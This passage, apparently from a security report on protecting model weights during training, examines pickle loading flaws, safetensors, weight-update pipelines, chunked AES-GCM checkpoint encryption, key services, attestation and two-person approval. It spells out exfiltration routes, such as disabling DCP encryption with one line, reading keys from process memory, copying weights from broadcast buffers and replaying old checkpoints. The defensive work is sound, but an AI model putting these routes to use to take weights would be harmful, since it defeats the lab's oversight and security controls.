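The restricted mode, set with `weights_only=True`, replaces Python's pickle interpreter with a stricter one that can call only the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors and simple values, and can't import anything during a load. `torch.load` has used this mode by default since PyTorch 2.6.

Of 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 had at least one model that the restricted mode rejects. Users can add functions to the permitted list, but some libraries turn the mode off so that their models keep loading. Any code in the training process can also turn it off, so the mode protects the process from the checkpoint file but not from research code that is already running there.

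Researchers have twice found ways past the restricted mode. The first flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run commands during a restricted load. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a Spanish government record, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. In the advisory, CERT.dk's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), Ji'an Zhou, who discovered the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had described the restricted mode as safe.

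Zhou also discovered the second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which became public nine months later, in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the official US record, lists all versions before 2.10.0 as vulnerable. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates it 8.8 and traces it to two missing checks:

- The interpreter applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of objects, which could overwrite unrelated memory.
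- It accepted files in which the stated number of elements in a tensor didn't match the data actually present.

Both mistakes can corrupt the loading process's memory, which may let an attacker run code. In version 2.7, DCP passes every tensor through this interpreter, so one malicious `.distcp` file could compromise a training process at a lab still on that version. Version 2.6.0 fixed the 2025 flaw, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the Linux distribution's package of that version as vulnerable to the second flaw.

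One outside researcher found both flaws within a year, and a state can assign a whole team to look for more. PyTorch's documentation warns that memory corruption may still be possible in restricted mode and that a file can still crash the process. *torch.load* also still carries the general warning, "Never load data from an untrusted source." Restricted mode is well worth using for ordinary training, but it's too weak to separate research code from a process that holds the keys to the weights.

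### Safetensors

Safetensors, a file format created by Hugging Face, does not use pickle. A file starts with a header in JSON, a plain text format, that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position. The raw numbers follow. Hugging Face caps the header at 100 MB, enough for several hundred thousand tensors. A loader needs only a few kinds of operation to read the file, and Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have examined the format.

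In April 2026, Hugging Face announced that the PyTorch Foundation had taken over the safetensors project (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*). The project's developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models. They also plan to load tensors onto accelerators without first copying them to host memory. This is meant to speed up loading, but it would also remove one of the plaintext copies that loading makes today.

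DCP can write tensors as safetensors, although it uses `torch.save` by default. Even with safetensors, the checkpoint still contains pickle, because DCP's ordinary file writer adds a pickled `.metadata` index. PyTorch also has a separate reader and writer for the safetensors files that Hugging Face's software uses.

Safetensors stores only tensors, and a training run needs more than that to resume. Adam's moments and the FP32 master weights are tensors, so they fit. Several Python objects don't:

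- The optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate for each group of weights.
- The state of the learning-rate schedule.
- The data loader's record of which documents the run has already used.
- Whatever else a researcher has put in the state dict.

Without the data loader's record, a resumed run would repeat or skip training data. Most of these objects can be reduced to a few numbers and short strings, which a lab can store as JSON with a fixed list of fields. The exception is the researchers' own objects, which can be of any type.

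### What a trusted process can safely load

Suppose a lab gives the decryption keys to a trusted process, and research code may only save or load checkpoints by name through that process. If the process unpickles anything that research code has influenced, such as a checkpoint it saved, an attacker who controls that code can run their own code inside the process and use the keys to read every checkpoint.

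Signing the files doesn't solve this. A signature proves that the trusted process wrote a file, but some of the contents came from research code. A malicious package could put an object with a crafted `__reduce__` method into the state dict, and the trusted process would save and sign it. At the next restart, the signature would be valid and loading the file would run the object's command.

The trusted process can store objects that don't fit a fixed format as plain bytes, without ever opening them, and return those bytes to the research process after a restart. If the objects contain malicious code, it runs only where research code already runs. This protection is weaker when a second team resumes from the first team's checkpoint, because the code then reaches that team's process too, though it still doesn't reach the keys.

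A checkpoint file that doesn't use pickle can still run code if the loader builds objects from what the file describes. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined loaders that are advertised as secure and restore a complete model from one file. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run code. The affected software included the "safe mode" of Keras, a machine-learning library that describes models in JSON. Safetensors avoids much of this risk because it stores only names and numbers, without a description of the model to rebuild.

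A checkpoint file can also make a loader read the wrong files without running any code. In version 2.7, DCP joins file names from the index to the checkpoint's directory without checking that the resulting path stays inside that directory. Research code that can edit an index could point it at a different checkpoint's files. A trusted process with access to both checkpoints would then read the other model's weights and pass them to a run that isn't authorized to have them.

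A trusted loader should therefore follow a few strict rules:

- It builds no Python objects from the file other than tensors, numbers and text.
- It compares the names, shapes and number formats of the tensors with a description of the run that someone has approved.
- It opens only files that belong to the requested checkpoint.
- It checks every position and length against the file's real size before reading.

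These rules add little time to loading, because the checks involve only the header and not the terabytes of numbers. Older checkpoints are harder to handle, since reading them requires pickle at least once. A lab can convert each one on an isolated machine that has no network connection and no keys to other checkpoints, and let only a safetensors file leave. Any malicious code in the old file would run on that machine but could not send the weights anywhere.

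### Conversion, evaluation and starting an inference server

Besides resuming a run, labs load checkpoints for purposes such as converting weights from the training layout to one that suits inference, and testing how a run is going. These loads don't need the optimizer state, so they read only the 2 TB of weights, which is the part a thief wants. Often they also combine the shards into a whole model. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.serialization* lists a Megatron Core function, `load_plain_tensors`, that loads a checkpoint's tensors without any sharding. The same module has functions that load only the descriptions of tensors, and a lab could let research code use those freely.

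Starting an inference server also requires loading a large set of weights. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that the inference software SGLang took about 527 seconds to start a server for Ling-2.6-1T, a trillion-parameter model. Loading weights from disk took 93.2% of that time, with each rank reading about 120 GB of safetensors. To avoid reloading the weights, LMSYS built a separate process that keeps them in accelerator memory while the server restarts.

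Like the trusted process described above, this process keeps running when the other program crashes, so that program doesn't have to reload the weights from storage. But LMSYS designed it for speed. The server maps the same accelerator memory and can read everything in it, and the weights now stay in that memory even when no server is running.

### Sending new weights to inference workers

Reinforcement learning requires loading weights constantly. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Separate inference workers usually generate the attempts, and they need the updated weights after each training step.

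*NeMo-DCR* (2026) describes a system for sending such updates between clusters and gives timings for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. A step takes 2.8 to 3.9 hours when the trainer waits for the inference workers, while training plus an update takes 26 to 28 minutes when the two work in parallel. A run can therefore send its weights to processes outside the training program about as often as it saves a checkpoint.

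Moonshot's own tool for this is checkpoint-engine. It runs next to the inference workers and holds the new weights in host memory, divided among its processes. PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine*, the tool's package page, describes an update in three stages:

1. Each process copies its share of the weights from host memory to its accelerator.
2. The processes broadcast the weights to one another, into a buffer that each shares with the inference worker on the same accelerator.
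3. Each inference worker copies the part it needs out of the buffer.

In the version on that page, updating Kimi K2 took 21.5 seconds on 256 GPUs running 16 copies of the model. *checkpoint-engine 0.4.0* (2026) reports 16 seconds for the same test.

The broadcast removes whatever protection sharding gave. Each worker in the test keeps only a sixteenth of the model, but every weight passes through the buffer during the update, up to 8 GiB at a time. A malicious worker could copy the weights as they pass through and have the complete model in 16 seconds, without needing a storage credential or contacting any other machine.

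New workers can also fetch weights directly from the host memory of existing ones, so plaintext has to stay in that memory between updates. To fetch them, a new worker loads `global_metas.pkl`, which describes where the weights are. Judging by its extension, this is another pickle file, and the documented commands require no further credential. An attacker may be able to run code in the new worker by replacing the file, or fetch the model with a copy of the file and access to the network.

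The instructions for trying the tool also allow a model's files to run code. Their command starts vLLM, a common inference server, with the option `--trust-remote-code`, which lets it run Python files that come with a model. A lab that copies this command lets code from the model's directory run in a process that will hold the weights, even if the weights themselves are in safetensors.

Weight updates can be sent well beyond a single cluster. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model based on Kimi K2.5, where an outside company, Fireworks AI, runs the inference. After every step, the trainer uploads the weight changes to a shared storage bucket, and each inference cluster downloads them and rebuilds the full model. A training step changes the weights only slightly, so the changes compress to a few gigabytes.

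*NeMo-DCR* estimates that sending a full trillion-parameter model over a 5-gigabit link takes at least 59 minutes, while sending only the changes, compressed by its method, takes two and a half to five minutes. But small updates are easier to steal. A thief who already has one version of the model can keep it current by copying the changes. When training starts from a public model such as Kimi K2.5, anyone can download the first version, and the complete series of changes is enough to rebuild the latest one.

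This also makes it harder to rely on limits on outgoing data, one of the measures in the SL5 draft. A limit that makes stealing 2 TB take six months still allows about 11 GB out a day, enough for an update of this size.

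## How to encrypt a sharded checkpoint, and what it costs in training time

Limiting outgoing data only slows a theft, but encrypting a checkpoint before it leaves the host makes a stolen copy useless to anyone without the key. Encryption need not take more than a few seconds per save. Most of the difficulty is in the file format. Encrypting the weights doesn't by itself stop an attacker from rearranging them, and PyTorch's hook for adding encryption doesn't cover all of the data.

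### AES-256-GCM

AES-256-GCM is a common choice for large amounts of data. AES is a cipher that turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key, here 256 bits long. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) applies AES to longer messages and also detects tampering, which makes the combination authenticated encryption. Each call takes four inputs:

- the key *K*;
- a nonce *N*, a 12-byte number that must never repeat under the same key;
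- the plaintext *P*;
- associated data *A*, which GCM protects against changes but does not encrypt.

The call returns a ciphertext *C* of the same length as the plaintext and a 16-byte tag. To encrypt block *i*, GCM runs AES on the nonce joined to a counter and combines the result with the plaintext by XOR (⊕), which flips a bit of the plaintext wherever the other input has a one:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ i + 1)

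To compute the tag, GCM takes the blocks of *A* and *C* and their lengths as a sequence X₁, X₂ and so on. It starts with Y = 0 and works through the sequence:

Y ← (Y ⊕ Xⱼ) · H, where H = AES_K(0)

Tag = Y ⊕ AES_K(N ‖ 1)

The multiplication is in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. The reader repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has practically no chance of changing a bit of *A* or *C* and still producing the right tag.

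These protections fail if a nonce repeats under the same key. The two messages then have the same mask, so C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′, and anyone who has both ciphertexts and one plaintext can calculate the other plaintext. This is a realistic danger for model weights because some runs start from a public model, which makes the contents of the first checkpoint public. If a later checkpoint reused the first one's key and nonces, a thief with both files could recover the new weights without breaking AES. A repeated nonce also helps an attacker find *H* and forge tags.

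### Dividing the checkpoint into chunks

GCM's block counter has 32 bits, which limits one encryption call to just under 64 GiB. In the example cluster, a rank's 28 GB would fit in one call, but a gathered 2 TB model file would need at least 30.

Even for a file that fits, one call is a poor choice. The tag covers the whole message, so the reader has to process all 28 GB before it can trust any of it, and a rank that resumes on a different number of accelerators needs only parts of the file. A better format encrypts fixed-size chunks, for example of 4 MiB. A save then works as follows:

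1. The software creates a random data key and a random identifier for this save. In the simplest version, all ranks share both.
2. Each rank divides the bytes of each tensor into 4 MiB chunks. The last chunk of a tensor may be shorter.
3. For each chunk, the rank forms a nonce from its own rank number (4 bytes) and a counter (8 bytes). No two ranks can then produce the same nonce.
4. It encrypts the chunk, with a description of where the chunk belongs as associated data.
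5. It writes the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag.
6. The coordinator writes an index that lists every tensor's shape, number format and chunks. It encrypts the index in the same way, because names and shapes reveal the architecture.

A 14 TB checkpoint has about 3.3 million chunks. The nonce and tag add 28 bytes to each chunk, or 93 MB in total, which is less than 0.001% of the checkpoint's size. Smaller chunks would add more overhead, and larger ones would make partial reads more wasteful.

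Chunks could even reduce the amount of data read in some restarts. When the example cluster lost a host, DCP read 28 TB to load 14 TB, because it reads each saved piece whole. A reader built for this format would fetch only the chunks that overlap the rows it needs. For a continuous range of rows, it would read less than 4 MiB of unneeded data at each end.

### Binding each chunk to its place

An attacker with write access to storage can move encrypted chunks around without being able to read them. Layers of a language model often have tensors of the same shape, so a program that checked only each chunk's own tag would load swapped chunks without an error. The associated data prevents this by tying each chunk to one position.

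| Field in the associated data | Substitution it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run | A chunk from a different model's checkpoint |
| Step and save identifier | A chunk from another save of the same run |
| Tensor name | The same part of a different layer |
| Offset within the tensor | Another chunk of the same tensor |

The reader has to build these fields from its own request. If it copied them from the file, an attacker could move a chunk together with its fields and the tag would still match. The encrypted index records how many chunks there should be, so the reader can detect missing ones.

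The run field also helps when an edited index points a trusted loader to another model's files, as described earlier. The loader would build associated data for the run it was asked to load, so every chunk of the other model would fail its check. A fresh key for each checkpoint would also make those chunks fail, but the run field still helps if someone makes a mistake with the keys.

Generating a random key for each save attempt prevents nonce reuse when a run saves the same step twice. A run that crashes after step 40,000 may restart from step 39,000 and reach 40,000 again with slightly different weights. If the software derived its key from the run and step, and its nonces from a counter, the second save would reuse the key and every nonce from the first.

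### Old checkpoints that are still valid

Associated data can't stop an attacker from presenting a complete old checkpoint. Suppose a storage administrator deletes everything after step 30,000. The training software looks for the latest complete checkpoint, finds the one from step 30,000 and successfully verifies every tag. The lab loses 10,000 steps of work, or perhaps unknowingly returns to a version of the model from before it fixed a serious flaw.

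Preventing such a replay requires a record that the storage system can't change. After each save, the coordinator would send the run, step, save identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the index to a separate log. Before a restart, the loader would compare the checkpoint with the latest entry. Researchers sometimes return to an earlier step, such as when training becomes unstable, so the check has to allow an older checkpoint when an authorized person names it. The log also needs protection against being restored from its own backup, or the attacker could roll back both the log and the checkpoint.

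### How long one key can last

NIST's specification for GCM allows at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) calls per key if the nonces are random. After that many calls, the chance that any two 12-byte nonces match is only about one in 8.6 billion, but a repeat would have severe consequences.

At 3.3 million calls per checkpoint, one key would last about 1,290 checkpoints. A run that saves every 14 minutes would reach the limit after 12.5 days, so a 54-day run like Llama 3's would need five keys. Counter-based nonces don't have this limit, but they depend on every process keeping its counter correct through crashes and restarts. An attacker's chance of distinguishing the ciphertext from random bytes also grows with the amount of data encrypted under one key. After 1,290 checkpoints, the key would have encrypted 18 petabytes, and that chance would be about one in 500 million.

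Using a new key for each checkpoint keeps a run far below these limits. With random nonces, the chance of a collision is then about one in 14 quadrillion per save. Separate keys also make it easier to delete a checkpoint, because destroying its key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten leftovers of failed saves. Generating 32 random bytes every 14 minutes takes negligible time, but a separate system has to store the keys and control access to them.

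### DCP's hook for transforming data

DCP has a hook where this encryption could run. A program can give the file writer a list of extensions that change the bytes on their way to storage. PyTorch's *torch / distributed / checkpoint / _extension.py* mentions encryption as a possible use, but it includes only an extension for Zstandard compression, and a note marks the whole file as experimental. In PyTorch's July 2026 documentation, the parameters for extensions still start with an underscore, a Python convention for things that may change without notice.

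For each item it saves, DCP wraps the output file in the extension, writes the item through the wrapper and records the extension's name in the index. In version 2.7, however, DCP does not save all data this way.

| Data | Does it pass through the extension? |
|---|---|
| Tensors in the default `torch.save` format | Yes |
| Other objects, such as settings and counters | Yes |
| Tensors in safetensors format | No |
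| `.metadata` index | No |

With safetensors, DCP collects the tensors and writes them directly to the file, so the extension would encrypt the learning rate and leave the weights in plaintext. This would be hard to notice because PyTorch still records the extension's name next to each tensor, and someone who checked the index would conclude that the tensors were encrypted. The error would probably appear only at the first restart, when the loader tried to decrypt plaintext.

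Version 2.7's ordinary file writer has no setting for safetensors, so a lab would run into this problem only with a specialized writer. The current documentation lists a format option alongside the extensions, and a program can set both. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.checkpoint._backports.filesystem* (2025), a copy of PyTorch code newer than version 2.7, has that option and still writes safetensors tensors and the index without passing them through the extension. A lab can check its own version by saving a tensor filled with one unusual value and searching the files for that value.

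The unprotected index is the more serious gap. It is a pickle file, so an attacker who replaces it can still run code in every rank at the next restart, and those ranks have the decryption key or can get it. Encrypting the tensors without protecting the index would therefore fail against malicious storage administrators, who are among the people the encryption is meant to stop.

When DCP loads a tensor, it uses the extensions the index lists for it, and if none are listed, it reads the file as ordinary data. An attacker can also exploit this by deleting the extension's name from the index and substituting unencrypted weights in the file, which DCP then loads without checking a tag. A safe reader would require encryption regardless of what the index lists.

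Some smaller problems follow from how general the interface is:

- An extension receives a stream of bytes but not the tensor's name or position, so it can't include them in the associated data.
- When loading, DCP creates the extension from a short piece of text in the index. The extension has to find the key elsewhere in the process or ask for it.
- If a program combines compression and encryption, the code appears to undo them in the wrong order when loading. It would try to decompress data that is still encrypted. A lab that wants both should write a single extension that does both.

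A lab can fix all of these without changing the rest of DCP. The internal functions that call the extensions already receive the tensor's name and position, so a lab could replace them with versions that pass these on. It could also replace the methods that read and write the index, and store the index as encrypted JSON. But it would then have to maintain its own storage code on top of internal functions that PyTorch may change.

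Encryption could also run in the background while training continues, because an asynchronous writer from NVIDIA (2024) passes DCP's extensions to the processes that write the files. This writer always uses the `torch.save` format, which avoids the safetensors gap, but it too writes the index outside the extensions.

### Why encryption inside the training process doesn't stop research code

Even a perfect extension would run in the same process as the research code, or in a copy of that process. Malicious code there has several ways around it:

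- It can copy the weights from the accelerator before the save begins.
- It can read the data on its way into the extension.
- It can find the key in memory and use it later on the stored files.
- It can turn the encryption off.

The last of these takes one line of Python that sets the writer's list of extensions to an empty list. The save still finishes normally, and later loads succeed because DCP accepts unencrypted tensors. Everyone involved would think the checkpoints were still encrypted, but anyone with a stolen storage credential could read them.

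An independent program could detect plaintext weights in a checkpoint without having the key, because most trained weights are small numbers with similar exponents, whereas ciphertext looks random. But this check would miss a checkpoint that malicious code had encrypted with a key the attacker also knows, since that file would look random too.

Encryption protects data only from those who don't have the key. A training process that saves and loads its own checkpoints needs both the plaintext and the key, and Python gives all code in a process the same access, so research code running there can read both. A better cipher wouldn't change this. A lab could reduce the damage by letting the process encrypt new checkpoints but not decrypt old ones. This would protect older versions of the model until the next restart, but not the weights then in the accelerator.

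The same reasoning applies to a compromised operating system, so encryption in the training process protects against two of the four adversaries, those at the storage system and on the network. This is still worth having because storage systems keep checkpoints for months, often under the control of people outside the lab, and a thief with only a storage credential would get nothing but ciphertext.

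### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei and two Chinese universities, reports measurements of encrypted model files. It extends safetensors so that a company can distribute a private model and control who can use it. It assumes that the attacker has the whole file but not the keys, and that the service that hands out the keys is trustworthy.

A CryptoTensors file keeps the safetensors header in plaintext, so tools can still list the tensors and load them one at a time. Each tensor has its own random data key, and a master key encrypts the data keys. The header also contains rules about who may obtain the master key and on what kind of machine. A digital signature covers the header, including the tag of every tensor, so an attacker can't swap two tensors without detection. For swaps within a file, this gives the same protection as putting names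 and offsets in the associated data.

Encrypted tensors take up exactly as much space as plaintext ones, and an ordinary safetensors loader can open the file. The paper describes this as an advantage, but it would be a risk in training, because a program not set up to decrypt the file could load random-looking bytes as weights without reporting an error.

Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, on one server with 512 GB of memory. They repeated each measurement 20 times. The results for the largest model in PyTorch were:

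| Operation | Safetensors | CryptoTensors, encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to a file | 76.9 s | 150.4 s |
| Loading all tensors | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
| Loading the model into the vLLM inference server | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

Once the model was loaded, encryption made no noticeable difference to how fast it ran.

Most of the added time goes into copying data in memory rather than encrypting it. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption added 0.21 seconds to saving, of which 0.17 went on an extra copy in memory and only 0.05 on the cipher. The cipher therefore encrypted at about 6.8 GB/s, and the loading times imply that it decrypted at about 5.6 GB/s. The extra copies also raised peak memory use by about 50% when saving to a file, and nearly tripled it when loading in PyTorch. For a lab trying to limit plaintext in host memory, this extra memory use matters more than the added time.

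The loading comparison also overstates the relative slowdown that decryption would cause in a real restart. The server stored its files on a single hard disk, which can't deliver 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, so the plaintext model must already have been in the operating system's cache. A training run that reads its checkpoint over a network waits much longer for the data, so decryption would take a smaller share of the total loading time.

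The CryptoTensors format suits a model that a company writes once and customers load many times, but a training run writes a checkpoint every few minutes and never reads most of them. The format has one tag per tensor, so a rank that needs a few rows has to decrypt the whole tensor. It also has no way to identify a training step or detect an old file.

The paper suggests encrypting only part of a model to save time. In its test, encrypting 10% of the tensors added about 5% to the save time. In a training checkpoint, Adam's two moments are worth encrypting, even though they make up 8 of the 14 TB and can't run the model. They determine how the weights change at each step, so they could help a thief estimate the current weights of a run that started from a public model and saved often. Leaving them unencrypted would save only about two seconds in the example that follows.

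### What encryption adds to the cost of saving

If a cluster of 1,024 hosts saves the 14 TB checkpoint, each host encrypts 13.7 GB, which takes 3.4 seconds at an assumed 4 GB/s per host. The assumption is cautious because Zhu and colleagues' measurement implies a higher rate for the cipher, and a host with eight ranks can encrypt in eight processes at once.

How much training time this costs depends on how often the run saves. A formula that John Young published in 1974 gives a good approximation. With *S* for the time a save takes, *F* for the average time between failures and *T* for the interval between saves, the share of time lost is roughly:

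S/T + T/(2F)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work that failures destroy, which on average is half an interval each. The sum is smallest when:

T = √(2SF), and the loss is then √(2S/F)

This is the formula from Saxena and colleagues quoted earlier, with restart time left out. Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days give an *F* of 3.1 hours. If a blocking save takes 30 seconds, the best interval is 13.6 minutes and the run loses 7.3% of its time. Encryption lengthens the save to 33.4 seconds, which raises the best interval to 14.4 minutes and the loss to 7.7%. On a cluster the size of Llama 3's, the extra 0.4 percentage points would be like leaving 67 of the 16,384 GPUs idle.

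Llama 3's failure rate is too high for this example because its training cluster had twice as many GPUs as the example's 1,024 hosts, which have eight each. Lablup's more recent run had about 30% more failures per GPU. The table also applies Lablup's rate to the 1,024 hosts, and includes a smaller and a larger cluster.

| Cluster | Time between failures | Save | Encryption | Time lost without encryption | Time lost with encryption |
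|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 hosts, Lablup's failure rate | 78 hours | 350 s | 56 s | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 1,024 hosts, Lablup's rate per GPU | 4.8 hours | 30 s | 3.4 s | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| 1,024 hosts, Llama 3's rate | 3.1 hours | 30 s | 3.4 s | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 12,500 hosts, one failure every 30 minutes | 0.5 hours | 30 s | 0.3 s | 18.3% | 18.3% |

The 350 seconds in the first row come from the write rate Lablup measured, and the 30 seconds are an assumption. Encryption makes almost no difference in the largest cluster. Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows, but each host has less to encrypt.

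A careless implementation could slow training more. CryptoTensors added 73 seconds to saving a 65 GB model, mostly for copying. If each host encrypted its 13.7 GB in a single process at that pace, it would need about 15 seconds, and the training time lost at Llama 3's failure rate would rise to 9.0%. The first optimization should therefore be to remove extra copies, which also leaves less plaintext in memory.

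A good implementation would add less training time than the table shows, because the table's figures are for hosts that finish encrypting before they start to write. A host can instead encrypt one chunk while it sends the previous one to storage. In a 30-second save, each host sends less than 0.5 GB/s, and the cipher is fast enough that storage speed would still determine how long the save takes.

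With asynchronous saves, encryption runs in the background. It still uses processor time, may keep the plaintext copy in memory a few seconds longer, and delays when the checkpoint is safe to restart from. With a 3.4-second delay and a failure every 3.1 hours, training loses 0.03% of its time on average, and decrypting the checkpoint after each failure takes about the same again.

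## Who can decrypt: key release, per-shard keys and secret sharing

Encrypting a checkpoint adds little training time, but it protects the weights only if the lab controls who gets the key. A 54-day run that saves every 14 minutes, with a new key for each save, creates about 5,500 keys. After a failure, the run needs the right key within minutes, at any hour.

### Envelope encryption

The usual way to manage so many keys is envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a master key encrypts, or wraps, the data key. The master key stays inside a key service, a separate system that wraps and unwraps data keys on request. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends creating a new data key for every write and storing the wrapped key near the data. A wrapped key cannot be decrypted without the service, so it can be stored in the same directory as the ciphertext. With AES-256-GCM,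 each wrapped key takes 60 bytes, so all 5,500 would fit in 330 kB.

The weights are never sent to the key service. Google's key service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, which is enough for a key but too small for a 4 MiB checkpoint chunk.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, points out that this means a thief needs permission from the key service instead of knowledge of a key. A lab can limit that permission, log its use and withdraw it, none of which it can do with a key that someone has already copied.

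### A save, and a restart at 3 a.m.

With a key service, an ordinary save goes like this:

1. The coordinator asks the service for a data key and names the run, the step and the save identifier.
2. The service checks the coordinator's identity and whether it may create keys for this run. It logs the request and returns the new key in two forms, plain and wrapped.
3. The coordinator passes the plain key to the other ranks over an encrypted connection, and each rank encrypts its shard.
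4. The coordinator stores the wrapped key next to the index, and every rank erases the plain one.

Nothing here requires permission to unwrap a key, so the service can let a process encrypt new checkpoints but not decrypt old ones.

Suppose a host fails at 3 a.m. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to hosts, stops the remaining processes and restarts the training program on the hosts that still work.

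1. The training program finds the latest checkpoint and reads its wrapped key.
2. It sends the wrapped key to the service, along with proof of its identity, typically a token from the scheduler.
3. The service checks the token and whether this job may unwrap keys for this run. It logs the request and returns the plain key.
4. The ranks decrypt their shards and training resumes.

When a key service releases keys without human approval, whatever it checks must already be on the machines. In an ordinary setup, it checks a token that belongs to the research job, and all code in the job can read that token. A malicious package can therefore send the same request and get the key. Encryption has then only moved the problem from the storage credential to the key credential.

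Default settings can give people decryption access without anyone deciding to grant it. If a customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, creates a key without writing a policy for it, AWS supplies one that gives the customer's whole account full access, including decryption. The account's general permission rules then determine who can use the key, and a lab may have written those rules long before it encrypted anything.

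A malicious request looks just like a restart in the service's log, but a lab can compare the log with the scheduler's record and investigate every unwrapped key that doesn't match a restart. This is practical only if one process requests the key for the whole job. Llama 3's cluster restarted about eight times a day, and if each of its 16,384 ranks had made a separate request, the log would have grown by about 127,000 entries a day. Malicious code could also wait for a real restart and copy the key then, which would leave nothing unusual in either record.

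### Releasing keys only to attested code

The service can instead check which software is requesting the key. It does this using attestation, a signed report from the hardware about the code running in an enclave. An enclave is a protected environment, such as a confidential VM, whose memory the host's operating system can't read. The report contains a measurement, a hash of the software.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use attestation to deliver finished models to inference servers. In their model provisioning procedure, the lab encrypts the model and can then keep the ciphertext in ordinary cloud storage. To load it, the enclave gets the key as follows:

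1. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service. Programs on the host only forward the data.
2. It sends the wrapped data key and an attestation document, which includes a public key that the enclave has just created.
3. The service verifies the document's signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
4. It unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

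Only the enclave has the matching private key, so a compromised operating system can't read the reply. Replaying an old attestation document doesn't help an attacker either, because the service would encrypt the reply for the enclave that produced the document.

The same exchange works for saving checkpoints. When an attested machine requests a new data key, AWS can return two copies, one encrypted with the master key and one that only that machine can decrypt. The field that normally holds the plaintext key stays empty. Customers can track these requests in AWS's audit log.

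Controlling key release is harder for training than for inference because researchers change training programs every day, while an inference enclave runs a generic loader that people can audit once and approve for months. If the lab approves each new measurement automatically, attestation proves only that the program is the one the researchers submitted, not that it protects the weights. If the measurement covers just the Python interpreter, and the program fetches its scripts after starting, the measurement stays the same whatever the scripts do. The lab must therefore release keys only to a small loader that runs no research code.

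Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover how to design confidential training, but they mention two options. A lab can harden its training servers and destroy the plaintext after encrypting the finished model, or it can train inside enclaves from the start. The first option would leave a long run's checkpoints in plaintext for months.

Even an attested loader could load another team's model if research code requested it, so each request should name the run, and the service should bind each wrapped key to its run with associated data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may start an old loader with a known flaw, which passes attestation as long as its measurement stays on the approved list. Old checkpoints stay readable after the measurement is removed, because the master key stays the same and newer loaders can still request its use.

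The paper compares three places to run the key service.

| Where the key service runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At the cloud provider | Built-in attestation checks | The provider, or anyone who can edit the key's policy, can decrypt |
| On the lab's own machine | The cloud account can't change the policy | The lab has to build the service and its attestation checks correctly |
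| Inside the enclave | The master key never leaves protected memory | Some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key |

The key release policy is often the easiest target. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over a cloud administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and edits the policy to permit decryption, without having to break any cipher or fool any attestation check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively calling for a key service inside the enclave. If the enclave has no permanent storage, that service would have to run without interruption and keep the master key in memory, so a power failure could leave the lab unable to decrypt any of its checkpoints.

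### Two-person approval and unattended restarts

The SL5 draft addresses policy edits and bribed administrators with dual authorization, where two people must approve an action before it takes effect. The draft lets each lab decide which actions need it, but emphasizes those that involve the most sensitive models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone with the highest of the draft's five levels of vetting. The draft treats this as especially important because a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. A lab could enforce the rule with software that waits for both approvals, or with split knowledge, where each person holds only part of a secret.

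Requiring two approvals for each key release conflicts with restarts that have to work while everyone is asleep. If the approvals take 15 minutes on average, a run that fails every 3.1 hours would spend about 7.5% of its time waiting for them, compared with the 0.4 percentage points it lost to encryption. With a failure every half hour, it would spend a third of its time waiting. People who approve eight identical requests a day also stop reading them.

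A better arrangement is for two people to approve the run once. Their grant would let one approved loader resume the latest checkpoint of one run, on the hosts assigned to it, until a set date. It could also cap the number of restarts. At Llama 3's average of eight a day, a cap of 20 would rarely get in the way. Two people would still have to approve anything outside the grant:

- going back to an older checkpoint;
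- loading the weights into another run or converting them for inference;
- adding a loader to the approved list;
- changing the grant or the key's policy.

It is unclear whether this satisfies the draft. Labs choose which actions need dual authorization, but a strict reader could count every restart as an operation on weights. Under the underlying NIST control, organizations should consider the risk of requiring two people when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response, but a stalled training run is unlikely to be such a case.

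Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to decrypt a model. A training run that restarts every few hours needs the service too often for that. The lab can still keep the service offline for models that have finished training, if those models have a separate master key.

### Does sharding protect the weights?

Sharding gives little protection against malicious research code, because the code runs on every rank and can normally use any rank's storage credential to open the whole checkpoint.

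Replicas weaken this protection further. Suppose the training software divides the trillion-parameter model's optimizer state across all 504 ranks but keeps 21 copies of the BF16 weights, each split over 24 ranks. Each rank then holds 83 GB of weights and 24 GB of optimizer state, which fits in a B200's memory. An attacker who controls the three hosts that share one copy, out of 63 in the cluster, has the complete model.

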